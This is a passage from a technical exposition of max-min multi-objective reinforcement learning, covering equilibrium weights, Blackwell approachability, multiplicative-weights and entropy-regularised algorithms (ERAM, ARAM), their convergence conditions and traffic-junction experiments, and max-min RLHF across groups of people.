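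The rival policy in the last two rows causes a more serious failure. In some training methods, people or models compare a policy's outputs with a rival's on several criteria instead of scoring the policy on its own, and the adversary picks both the criterion and the rival. Suppose there are two ways of driving, A and B. A always wins on comfort, B always wins on speed, and when both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. If the learner plays A with probability $p$ and the rival plays A with probability $q$, the learner wins on comfort with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p-q)$ and on speed with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(p-q)$, so it wins on its worse criterion with probability $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12|p-q|$. If the learner sees the rival's policy first, it copies that policy and wins on either criterion with probability ½. If it must commit first, it does best with an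 even mixture, but a rival that plays pure A or pure B then reduces its probability of winning on the worse criterion to ¼.

The swap that fails is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \min_k P_k(\pi,\pi') \;<\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\pi} \min_k P_k(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $P_k(\pi,\pi')$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ beats the rival $\pi'$ on criterion $k$. The minimum over criteria of linear functions is concave in the rival's probabilities, whereas the minimax theorem needs it to be convex. With fixed weights on the criteria the difficulty disappears, and Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, state the minimax equality for that case even when play extends over many steps.

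An adversary that randomises jointly over criterion and rival also restores the swap. In the example, it tests comfort against A half the time and speed against B the other half. The learner wins the first comparison with probability $p/2$ and the second with probability $(1-p)/2$, so its average is ¼ for every $p$. The payoff is linear in the joint distribution, so the existence proof applies again, and the game value is what the learner could secure by moving first. The adversary's choices of criterion and rival must be correlated, because if it draws them independently, a learner who knows both distributions can copy the rival's and get ½.

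David Blackwell identified this problem in 1956 for games with vector payoffs. He asked whether a player can keep the payoff vector inside a chosen target set, such as "wins at least half the comparisons on both criteria". In the driving example, the learner can do this after seeing the rival, but no policy fixed in advance can. As Abernethy and colleagues recount, Blackwell proved that if a player can reach a closed convex target set when it sees the opponent's strategy first, then in repeated play it can make its average payoff approach that set by adapting to past rounds. A policy that stays fixed after training cannot adapt this way.

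In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) therefore handle one-shot problems by choosing the policy whose largest distance from the target set is smallest. They prove that finding this policy is a convex problem when the target set is convex. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a regularised version for language models, the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner, which also needs no equilibrium between the two policies. Blackwell's result does not affect the basic game over reward weights, because the adversary in that game has no influence on the value vector itself.

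### What the equilibrium weights mean

The equilibrium weights depend on which policies are possible. They are not the algorithm's best guess at the true weights, because nothing in the game provides evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose engineers improve B in the three-policy example from (0, 0.8) to (0, 2). The weights at which A and B tie then move from (4/9, 5/9) to (2/3, 1/3). The second component loses weight because it has become easier to earn, although the designer's preferences have not changed.

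Park and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated junction, with one reward component for the waiting time on each road. They sent more traffic in from the north and south. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. These weights reflect congestion and don't mean that northern drivers matter more.

When the weights are unique, each one is the rate at which the game value rises if every policy earns slightly more on that component. In the three-policy example, adding 0.5 to every policy's second total raises the game value from 0.444 to 0.722, an increase of 5/9 of 0.5. A designer could use these rates to decide which component to improve first, but they depend on the units.

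### Why training on the equilibrium weights can fail

A second mistake is to treat the weights as the output of the game, then fix them and train an ordinary policy on the weighted sum. At weights (4/9, 5/9), A and B have the same weighted sum, so ordinary training may return A alone, whose worst component is zero. The equilibrium policy is always a best reply to the equilibrium weights, but other best replies may be much less robust.

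Park and colleagues call this indeterminacy and show it in a task with a single state and per-step rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The dual problem gives equal weights and the correct game value, $3/(2(1-\gamma))$, but each of the two tied deterministic policies earns zero on one reward component. More precise weights would not help, because the two policies tie exactly at the correct weights and any error makes the learner choose one of them all the time.

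The same difficulty arises with objectives other than max-min. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a task with a required minimum on each reward where no weighted sum of the rewards induces the desired policy. To solve it, they keep adjusting the weights while the policy runs and let the policy observe them. Bhatia and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons, where in some problems every fixed weighting either selects the wrong policy or makes all policies tie. This happens in the comfort-and-speed example, where equal weights make all policies tie and any other weights select pure A or pure B.

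Bhatia and colleagues also tested whether people like the mixtures that fixed weights miss. They had 50 people compare five simulated driving policies on five criteria, and all nine weightings they tried selected the same single policy. In a second round, 27 of 41 people preferred a mixture found using one target set over that policy. Another mixture, from a different target set, lost to it by 71 to 29 per cent. The study supports the claim that a mixture can be better, but the target set evidently matters a lot.

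A strictly concave regulariser on the policy removes the tie. If two different policies both had the highest regularised payoff, a policy between them would score strictly higher, so they could not both be best. Entropy has this effect. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) uses the known result that the best entropy-regularised policy for a fixed reward exists and is unique. In the three-policy example, treated as a single choice among A, B and C, the unique best reply to weights $w$ plays each policy with probability proportional to $\exp(w\cdot V/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the size of the entropy bonus.

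| $\tau$ | Equilibrium weights | Worst component at equilibrium | Worst component after training with the first weight 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.444 | 0 |
| 0.01 | (0.443, 0.557) | 0.444 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | (0.432, 0.568) | 0.434 | 0.407 |

With any positive $\tau$, training on the exact equilibrium weights of the regularised game recovers that game's equilibrium policy. But with a very small bonus, a slight error in the weights still moves the learned policy most of the way to A. The larger bonus lowers the guarantee by 0.01, but the same error then changes the policy far less. Regularising only the weight player would not help here, because A and B would still tie once the weights were fixed.

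### Max-min policies, equilibria and stationary points

Theorems in this literature use similar names for different results. A max-min policy has the highest worst-case payoff among the policies the learner may use. Such a policy can exist without an equilibrium, as C does when mixing is forbidden, but the policy in a Nash equilibrium is always a max-min policy for the same game.

A stationary point is much weaker. It requires only that small changes to either player's parameters bring no first-order gain, and analyses of gradient training for neural networks often establish only this. For example, if the car that had to exit and then park never does either, raising one probability alone doesn't change its return, so both derivatives are zero. If every component rewards the same manoeuvre, this policy is stationary under any weights, although it earns 0 and the best policy earns $\gamma$.

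The equilibrium an algorithm finds can also belong to a different game from the original max-min problem. Byeon and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the equilibrium of a game with entropy terms for both players. The weight player's term pulls the weights towards equality, which changes the policy. In the three-policy example without policy entropy, a weight-entropy coefficient of 1 makes the learner play A with probability 0.57 and lowers its worst component from 0.444 to 0.345. With a coefficient above about 4.5, it plays A alone. For this example, the convergence theorem requires a weight-entropy coefficient above 100, however large the policy's own entropy bonus, and that keeps the weights within a quarter of a percentage point of equal. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may well converge with smaller coefficients. However, the theorem does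 not establish convergence to a policy close to the original max-min solution.

A designer can check a trained policy and its weights directly, without relying on the theorem. When all weights are allowed, the lowest component of the policy's return is a lower bound on the game value. The highest weighted return that any policy can achieve under the trained weights is an upper bound. For an even mixture of A and B with equal weights, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.5, so the mixture's worst case is within 0.1 of the best possible. For A alone with weights (4/9, 5/9), the bounds are 0 and 4/9, and the wide gap reveals that A only ties for the best return under these weights and has a poor worst case. In a large task, computing the upper bound requires another training run with the weights fixed. If that run stops short of the best policy, the gap will look smaller than it is.

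## Computing the equilibrium

For a small task with known transition probabilities, a linear program over occupancy measures finds the saddle point. In a large simulator, the learner has to find it through repeated play, in which the policy trains against some weights and the weight player then adjusts them. Whether this finds the saddle point depends on how each player responds and on which policy the designer keeps at the end.

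### Why best replies cycle

Suppose each player in the three-policy example picks its best reply to the other's last move. If the weights start equal, the learner picks A, with value vector (1, 0). The weight player then puts all the weight on the second component, the learner switches to B, the weight moves to the first component, and the learner returns to A. This cycle repeats forever, and each policy in it has a worst component of zero. Averaging over the cycle gives half A and half B, with value vector (0.5, 0.4). This raises the worst component to 0.4, but it stays below the game value of 4/9 however long the players continue.

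Smaller steps don't remove the cycle. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) uses it as the standard example of a game that cycles under the replicator dynamics, in which each player continuously shifts probability towards whichever options are currently doing well. According to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023), when an equilibrium gives every option positive probability, as this one does, the players circle it at a constant Kullback-Leibler divergence. With discrete steps, the strategies drift away from such an equilibrium towards the boundary, a 2018 result by Bailey and Piliouras that *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with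 No Regret Learning* (2020) recounts. In both cases, the time averages of the strategies still converge to equilibrium.

### The regret argument

A player's average regret is how much better it would have done per round with the best single choice in hindsight. Let $w_t$ and $\pi_t$ be the choices in round $t$ of $T$. The regrets of the policy player and the weight player are

$$R_\pi = \max_\pi \frac1T\sum_t w_t\cdot V(\pi) - \frac1T\sum_t w_t\cdot V(\pi_t),$$

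$$R_w = \frac1T\sum_t w_t\cdot V(\pi_t) - \min_w \frac1T\sum_t w\cdot V(\pi_t).$$

Adding them cancels the payoff the players actually received. Write $\bar w$ for the average weights and $\bar\psi$ for the mixed policy that draws one of the $T$ policies with equal probability. Because the payoff is linear,

$$R_\pi + R_w = \max_\pi \bar w\cdot V(\pi) - \min_w w\cdot V(\bar\psi).$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap, the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the game value introduced earlier. If both regrets are small, so is the gap, and the mixed policy secures nearly the game value. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to solve a wider class of problems, in which the objective can be any convex function of the occupancy measure.

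The argument also shows why the best-reply cycle fails. The players' payoff averages 0.9, because the learner always moves after seeing the weights. The weight player could have held it to 0.4 by keeping all the weight on the second component, so its regret is 0.5. The learner's regret is −0.4, so the gap, which is the sum of the two regrets, stays at 0.1.

A policy player that gives a best reply to the current weights in every round never has positive regret, because no fixed policy can do better in any round. Only the weight player therefore needs a learning rule that keeps regret low. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. Its policy player can be any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its weight player uses online gradient descent, which moves the weights in a direction that lowers the latest policy's score,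 then projects them back onto the allowed set.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire use a different rule for the weight player, which they took from Freund and Schapire's work on repeated games. With $K$ components, each giving rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Choose the number of rounds $T$ and set a shrink factor $b = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln K/T})$, which is slightly below 1.
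2. Give every component a score $W_k = 1$.
3. At the start of each round, divide the scores by their sum to get the weights $w$.
4. Train a policy on the reward $w_1r_1+\dots+w_Kr_K$ until it is within $\varepsilon_P$ of the best.
5. Estimate that policy's value vector to within $\varepsilon_F$ on each component.
6. Rescale each total to $g_k = \big((1-\gamma)(V_k - V_k^E) + 2\big)/4$, where $V_k^E$ is the expert's total, or zero without an expert. This puts $g_k$ between 0 and 1.
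7. Multiply each score $W_k$ by $b^{\,g_k}$ and begin the next round.
8. After $T$ rounds, return the mixed policy that draws each trained policy with probability $1/T$.

Step 7 shrinks the scores of components on which the policy did well, so relative weight moves to the others. To see why this gives low regret, follow the sum of the scores. For $g$ between 0 and 1, $b^{\,g} \le 1-(1-b)g$, so each round multiplies the sum by at most $\exp(-(1-b)\,w_t\cdot g_t)$. After $T$ rounds the sum is therefore at most $K\exp(-(1-b)\sum_t w_t\cdot g_t)$. It is also at least as large as any single score, $b^{\sum_t g_{t,k}}$. Taking logarithms gives, for every component $k$,

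$$\sum_t w_t\cdot g_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/b)\sum_t g_{t,k}}{1-b}.$$

With the chosen $b$, the average regret is at most $\sqrt{2\ln K/T} + \ln K/T$ on the rescaled payoff.

Syed and Schapire turn this into a number of rounds. Without an expert, the returned policy earns at least the game value minus $\varepsilon$ under the true weights if

$$T \ge \frac{9\ln K}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad \varepsilon' \le \frac{\varepsilon - (2\varepsilon_F + \varepsilon_P + 2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma))}{3},$$

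where $\varepsilon_R$ is the representation error, the largest gap between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the components. For ten components and $\varepsilon'(1-\gamma) = 0.05$, this means about 4,145 rounds, each of which solves a full reinforcement-learning problem. The accuracy this buys is modest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon'$ is 0.5, so even with no other errors the guarantee is within 1.5 of the game value, on totals that run from −10 to 10. Halving that error takes four times as many rounds. More rounds do nothing about $\varepsilon_P$, $\varepsilon_F$ or $\varepsilon_R$.

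The bound on the number of rounds for multiplicative weights grows only logarithmically with the number of components, $K$. The bound for Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm grows as $K\ln K$. Gradient descent also scales less well than multiplicative weights. With ten components and totals between 0 and 1, it would need about four times as many rounds under the regret bound that Miryoosefi and colleagues use. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict how many rounds a particular task will take.

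The version with an expert also needs demonstrations. The same theorem requires about 4,800 of them for ten components, the same accuracy and a 5 per cent chance of failure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with an entropy bonus the excess error in imitating the expert falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, where earlier analyses gave $1/\sqrt n$. They measure that error by the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, so the result is more about imitating the expert than beating the expert.

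A different game allows faster convergence. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, by Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, presents a method whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, rather than with $1/\varepsilon^2$ as in methods like the one above. The method lets the weights range over a Euclidean ball, which turns the game into finding the attainable value vector closest to the expert's. But the ball includes negative weights, so the learner can only match the expert.

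### Returning the mixture

The three-policy example is small enough to run the multiplicative rule by hand. Here the shrink factor is ½ and the totals need no rescaling.

| Round | Weight on first component | Best reply | Worst component of the mixture so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0.333 | B | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.465 | A | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.303 | B | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.431 | B | 0.400 |
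| 6 | 0.569 | A | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.398 | B | 0.429 |
| 8 | 0.535 | A | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.365 | B | 0.444 |

After nine rounds the learner has played A four times and B five times. Both scores equal 1/16, so the weights are back at one half and the same nine rounds repeat forever. The mixture is now exactly the equilibrium, but the last policy is B, which secures nothing. A designer who keeps only the final network, as is usual in deep learning, therefore has no guarantee.

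The average weights over the nine rounds are still slightly off, at (0.433, 0.567) instead of (0.444, 0.556), which leaves a duality gap of about 0.009. Shrink factors closer to 1 reduce this error.

Syed and Schapire correctly remark that if the designer wants a single policy, at least one member of the mixture satisfies the guarantee. This is of limited use because which member satisfies it depends on the true weights, which the designer doesn't know. It is A if only the first component matters and B if only the second does.

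In a small task, the designer can average the policies' occupancy measures to get a single policy with the mixture's value vector. For large networks, the practical option is to store the policies and draw one at the start of each run. The policies need not keep equal probabilities. Given estimates of their value vectors, a small linear program finds the mixture whose smallest component is largest. In the example, A and B are both available after two rounds, and the program immediately gives the 4/9 mixture. The designer should then re-estimate that mixture's totals on fresh runs, because the program tends to favour policies whose totals were overestimated.

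### Searching over the weights directly

Park and colleagues search over the weights alone. For each weight vector $w$, let $L(w)$ be the highest return any policy achieves on the weighted reward, including an entropy bonus. They prove that $L$ is convex and that the bonus makes it differentiable, so gradient descent can find the equilibrium weights and the policy that goes with them.

They found no closed formula for the gradient of $L$, so they estimate it. Each step randomly perturbs the weights about 20 times, briefly trains a copy of the value network on each perturbed version, and fits a straight line to the resulting returns. The method uses the slope of that line to update the weights. With fewer perturbations, the worst road at their simulated junction did worse. In a maze with one item of one type and three of another, the learner collected nearly all of both, averaging 0.96 and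 2.88.

The 20 copies are unnecessary. When the best policy is unique, the gradient of the optimal weighted return with respect to the weights is that policy's value vector, because the policy change caused by a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the return. A network that predicts every component's return therefore gives the direction in which to move the weights.

### One loop for both players

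Byeon and colleagues use the value vector in this way and update both players a little in each iteration. They call the method ERAM, for entropy-regularised adversary for max-min multi-objective reinforcement learning. It plays the game

$$\max_\pi\min_w \; w\cdot V(\pi) + \tau \tilde H(\pi) - \tau_w H(w),$$

where $\tilde H(\pi)$ is the expected discounted entropy of the policy's actions and $H(w) = -\sum_k w_k\ln w_k$ is the entropy of the weights. The coefficients $\tau$ and $\tau_w$ set the strength of the two entropy terms.

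For finitely many states and actions, the policy update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_t(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\,Q_t(s,a)\Big), \qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{\eta\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected return, under the current weights and with the entropy bonus, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards, and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight update is

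$$w_{t+1}(k) \propto w_t(k)^{\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1-\beta}{\tau_w}\,V_k(\pi_t)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda\tau_w},$$

with step size $\lambda$. It comes from choosing the weights that maximise

$$-\lambda\, w\cdot V(\pi_t) + \lambda\tau_w H(w) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,w_t),$$

that is, a low payoff for the policy, a spread of weight and closeness to the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1+\lambda\tau_w)\ln w(k) = \ln w_t(k) - \lambda V_k(\pi_t)$ plus a constant, and dividing through gives the update.

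Both formulas are geometric averages of the old choice and a softened reply to the opponent. At $\beta = 1$ the weights stay fixed, and at $\beta = 0$ they equal the reply, which is proportional to $\exp(-V_k/\tau_w)$. As $\tau_w$ shrinks with $\lambda$ fixed, the rule approaches $w_{t+1}(k)\propto w_t(k)\exp(-\lambda V_k)$, which is multiplicative weights again. The main change from the 2007 method is the exponent $\beta$ on the old weights. It gradually reduces the influence of earlier rounds and pulls the weights towards equality, which damps the cycle.

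The two players must also move at different speeds. The convergence proof sets $\alpha = 1-\epsilon$ and $\beta = 1-\epsilon^2$ for a small $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the policy moves 5 per cent of the way to its reply in each iteration, and the weights move 0.25 per cent of the way to theirs. Byeon and colleagues explain only that the policy has to update faster than the weights. A likely reason is that the policy then stays close to its best reply, so the slow weights in effect descend the convex function $L$.

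### What the convergence theorem requires

According to the main theorem, the errors in the policy, the weights and the action values all shrink at least as fast as $(1-\epsilon^2/2)^t$. The final policy therefore approaches equilibrium (last-iterate convergence), so the designer can return it and discard the rest. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the proof requires $\epsilon$ below about 0.055, and at that limit reducing the errors a thousandfold takes about 4,600 iterations. Each iteration takes much less computation than a round of the multiplicative-weights algorithm, because it evaluates and adjusts the current policy instead of fully training one. The theorem also covers inexact evaluation, but its bound multiplies an evaluation error $\delta$ by a constant over $\epsilon^2$, and $1/\epsilon^2$ is more than 300 even at the largest allowed $\epsilon$.

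The condition on the weight regulariser is much harder to meet. The theorem assumes

$$\tau_w \ge \frac{12K\,(r_{\max} + \tau\ln|A|)^2}{\tau(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $|A|$ the number of actions. For two components, rewards up to 1, four actions, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 3.1 million.

The appendix uses the same condition, so this is not a misprint. The proof tracks how an error in the policy changes its value vector, how the weights respond, and how the new weights change the action values that the policy learns from. For the errors to die out, the product of these effects has to stay below a margin proportional to $1-\gamma$. That product can grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which gives the fourth power. Only $\tau_w$ can offset this growth, by making the weights less responsive. Using the appendix's exact constants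 instead of its rounded ones lowers the requirement to 2.6 million, and even the most favourable choice of $\tau$ in the stated condition leaves it above 1.3 million.

With $\tau_w$ at 3.1 million, the weights barely react to anything. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two components' totals differ by at most 10, and the equilibrium weights differ from one half by less than one part in a million. Solving the inner minimisation shows what the learner then optimises:

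$$\min_w\big[w\cdot V - \tau_w H(w)\big] = -\tau_w\ln\sum_k e^{-V_k/\tau_w} \approx \text{mean}(V) - \frac{\text{variance}(V)}{2\tau_w} - \tau_w\ln K.$$

The last term is a constant, and the variance term is at most a few millionths. That leaves the plain average of the components, which is the objective the game was meant to replace.

The three-policy example shows how much the required $\tau_w$ can lower the worst total. Suppose A, B and C are three actions in a single-state task with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the game value is 4.44. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the required $\tau_w$ of about 3 million, the equilibrium policy plays A 58 per cent of the time and its worst total is 2.5. Even that total comes from the policy's entropy bonus, not from the weight player. With $\tau_w = 0.05$, the worst total would be about 4.3.

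Byeon and colleagues also note that the regularised solution is close to the original max-min solution when both coefficients are small. The weight regulariser lowers the worst component by at most $\tau_w\ln K$, so with two components, keeping that loss below 0.1 requires a $\tau_w$ of at most 0.14. The convergence theorem requires a value about twenty million times larger, so no setting in this example guarantees both convergence and a solution that close to the original. The method may still converge with a small $\tau_w$, but the evidence that it protects against wrong weights has to come from the experiments.

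### What the experiments used

The experiments used values far from those the theorem requires. Byeon and colleagues generated 50 small random tasks in each of three sizes, with two to four states and actions and two to six components. They set $\tau$ and $\tau_w$ to 0.05, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards from 1 to 20. For the smallest of these tasks, the theorem would have required a $\tau_w$ of about 31 billion. They measured the duality gap in the original game, without the entropy terms, and it fell quickly over 5,000 steps in all three sizes. At these settings, the regularisers can lower the worst component by at most about 1.5, on returns between 20 and 400. This is good evidence that the method finds robust policies in tiny tasks at settings the theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison on three random tasks, the method of Park and colleagues kept oscillating, while ERAM settled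 near the optimal value.

For larger tasks a neural network replaces the table of action probabilities, and the policy update becomes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Byeon and colleagues also introduce a variant called ARAM, which pulls the weights towards a changing reference $c$ instead of towards equality. It multiplies each weight in the update by $c_k^{\,1-\beta}$, where

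$$c = \text{softmax}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_k\, r_{k'}]\big)$$

and $k'$ is the component that did worst in the previous batch. Components that tend to have large rewards of the same sign as the worst one get more weight, so the policy works on related problems together. The paper calls this a correlation, but it does not subtract the averages, so the reference depends on the units and zero points of the rewards. The convergence theorem does not cover ARAM.

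The main test was a simulated four-way junction with one reward per road or, in the largest version, one per lane. Each reward is the negative of the waiting time. The comparison included the perturbed-weights method of Park and colleagues, a PPO learner that puts all the weight on the latest worst component (GGF-PPO), and two variants of deep Q-learning. One variant maximises the average reward. The other, GGF-DQN, maximises the expected minimum within an episode. This is a different goal, on which a coin flip between A and B would score zero because one component is zero in every episode.

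| Method | 4 roads | 4 roads, uneven traffic | 16 lanes, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Perturbed weights | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average reward | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The entries are the return on the worst road or lane, averaged over five training runs. The fairest test of the weight rule is ERAM against GGF-PPO, since both train the policy with PPO. ERAM's worst wait was about a fifth shorter than GGF-PPO's in all three versions. Comparisons with the other methods also reflect differences between PPO and Q-learning. Byeon and colleagues picked the best settings for each version from a grid of 63 combinations of $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and the table has no error bars, so small differences, such as the one between ARAM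 and ERAM with uneven traffic on four roads, mean little.

That difference reverses under Park and colleagues' scoring, which averages the returns over training runs before taking the minimum. ERAM then scores −2,568 and ARAM −2,589. Averaging first can hide failures. If one run learns A and another learns B, the averaged value vector is (0.5, 0.4), whose minimum is 0.4, although each policy's own minimum is 0. Byeon and colleagues therefore take each run's minimum first, which is the right choice when the designer will deploy a single run.

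The chosen settings correspond to a $\tau_w$ of about 2.5 to 16 for ERAM, which is small compared with returns in the thousands. They also do not follow the theorem's guidance on speed. The ERAM weights moved a third to a half of the way to their reply at each update. In the 16-lane version, the best ARAM setting moved them 99 per cent of the way, which almost discards the old weights. ERAM did poorly when it kept so little of the old weights. Elsewhere, both methods were found to be fairly insensitive to the settings.

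| Task | ARAM | ERAM | Perturbed weights | GGF-PPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserving two species | 31 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 4 |
| Robot arm with four targets | 25.27 | 25.13 | 23.54 | 24.32 | 22.44 |
| Maze with two kinds of item | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 0.12 |

On three further tasks, ARAM's worst component was again higher than any other method's, though ERAM only tied with two older methods at conserving sea otters and the abalone they eat. The computational savings are clearer. On the four-road junction, ERAM trained in 111 minutes, compared with 346 for the perturbed-weights method, and each weight update used 13,704 network parameters instead of 274,084. GGF-PPO took 122 minutes, so the smoother weight rule adds almost no training time.

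All of these experiments score a policy by the reward component on which it does worst. They show that the algorithms solve the game reasonably well, but not how the policies perform when the components describe the true reward badly.

### Diagnosing a training run

The duality gap is the most informative single number, and splitting it shows which player is behind. For a policy $\pi$ and weights $w$,

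$$\text{gap} = \big[\max_{\pi'} w\cdot V(\pi') - w\cdot V(\pi)\big] + \big[w\cdot V(\pi) - \min_k V_k(\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the learner could gain by training longer on the current weights. If it is large, the policy needs more updates per weight update, or the weight player needs to be slower. The second bracket is what the weight player could gain, and it takes almost no computation because it uses only the current value vector. If the second bracket stays large while the first is small, the weights are lagging, $\tau_w$ is too big, or the policy is one of several tied best replies.

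Stable weights do not prove that training succeeded. As the three-policy example showed, a large $\tau_w$ can make a learner without an entropy bonus settle on A alone. At $\tau_w = 5$, the weights converge to (0.45, 0.55) and the training curves would look perfect, but the second bracket is 0.45.

Plotting the weights and every component's return throughout training is also useful. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes such plots for traffic and pandemic simulators, with one curve for each of three reward terms. Its algorithm alternates gradient steps on the policy with an exact worst-case reward, and the paper proves convergence only to an approximate stationary point, so the plots provide information beyond the theorem. If the weights swing back and forth, their running averages help distinguish a harmless cycle from a drift. In the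 nine-round example, the first weight moves between 0.30 and 0.57 forever, but the mixture is sound. When the weights cycle like this, the designer can return a mixture of saved policies, or reduce $\lambda$ or raise $\tau_w$ slightly until the last policy settles. Picking the checkpoint with the best weighted return would be a mistake, because the weights differ between checkpoints.

The weights may stay on one component because the equilibrium is there, as when a zero point makes that component the lowest for every policy worth considering. They can also stay there because the weight player moved too fast. Under plain multiplicative weights, a component whose weight has fallen to one in a million recovers slowly. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a difference of 0.5 between the totals, it takes about 280 rounds to match the other component's weight. A positive $\tau_w$ or a minimum weight prevents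 this.

A broken reward component can stop learning altogether. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a reward of −1 at every step whatever the policy does, and all other rewards are positive. The weight player puts all the weight on that component, so the weighted reward no longer depends on the policy. The duality gap is then zero for every policy, so it doesn't reveal the fault. Training a policy on the suspect component alone does reveal it, because the policy's return doesn't rise.

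## Playing the game with language models

When the policy is a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Developers rarely write a reward for responses by hand. Instead, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another equal to the difference between their scores. The language model then trains to maximise

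$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and the penalty, with strength $\beta$, discourages large departures from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With several reward models, $V_k(\pi)$ is the average score that the $k$-th reward model gives to the responses of policy $\pi$. The score is given at the end of the response, so there is no discounting.

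### Groups of people as reward components

The reward components can represent groups of people instead of attributes such as helpfulness and safety. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), each component is one group's reward model, and the weight player picks the group that the policy serves worst. The objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which is to maximise the utility of a society's worst-off member.

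They first argue that a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons can override a minority's preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from people who prefer response 1 to response 2 nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent come from people who prefer response 2 equally often. Response 1 then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the pooled comparisons. A reward model that fits these data perfectly gives response 1 the higher score, and training then steers the policy away from what the minority wants.

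The paper's "impossibility result" puts a lower bound on this loss. For a group that supplies a share $\eta$ of the feedback, the alignment gap is the difference between what a policy trained for that group alone would earn on the group's own regularised objective and what the pooled policy earns. The theorem states that

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,(1-\eta)\,\epsilon}{\beta^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $c$ collects the model's other constants, such as the bound on the size of the reward model's features. The bound grows as the group shrinks, as its preferences diverge from everyone else's, and as the penalty $\beta$ weakens. (The proof sketch bounds the gap by the square of the error in the reward, which should also square $\epsilon(1-\eta)$. The qualitative conclusion would be the same.)

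The theorem rules out less than its name suggests. It compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group, and when groups want different things, any shared policy falls short for at least one of them. If we treat the two components of the three-policy example as two groups and ignore the penalty, the groups' own best policies earn 1 and 0.8. Policy A, the choice under equal weights, leaves gaps of 0 and 0.8, while the max-min mixture leaves gaps of 0.56 and 0.36. The mixture reduces the second group's gap but creates one for the first.

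In practice nobody labels the groups, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer them. They start with several reward models, assign each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat. At each step of policy training, they then find the group with the lowest average score and take a PPO step on its reward, with the KL penalty. Like GGF-PPO at the traffic junction, this puts all the weight on whichever component is currently worst, so the policy may cycle.

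In a first test with the small language model GPT-2, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case because the two preferences barely conflict.

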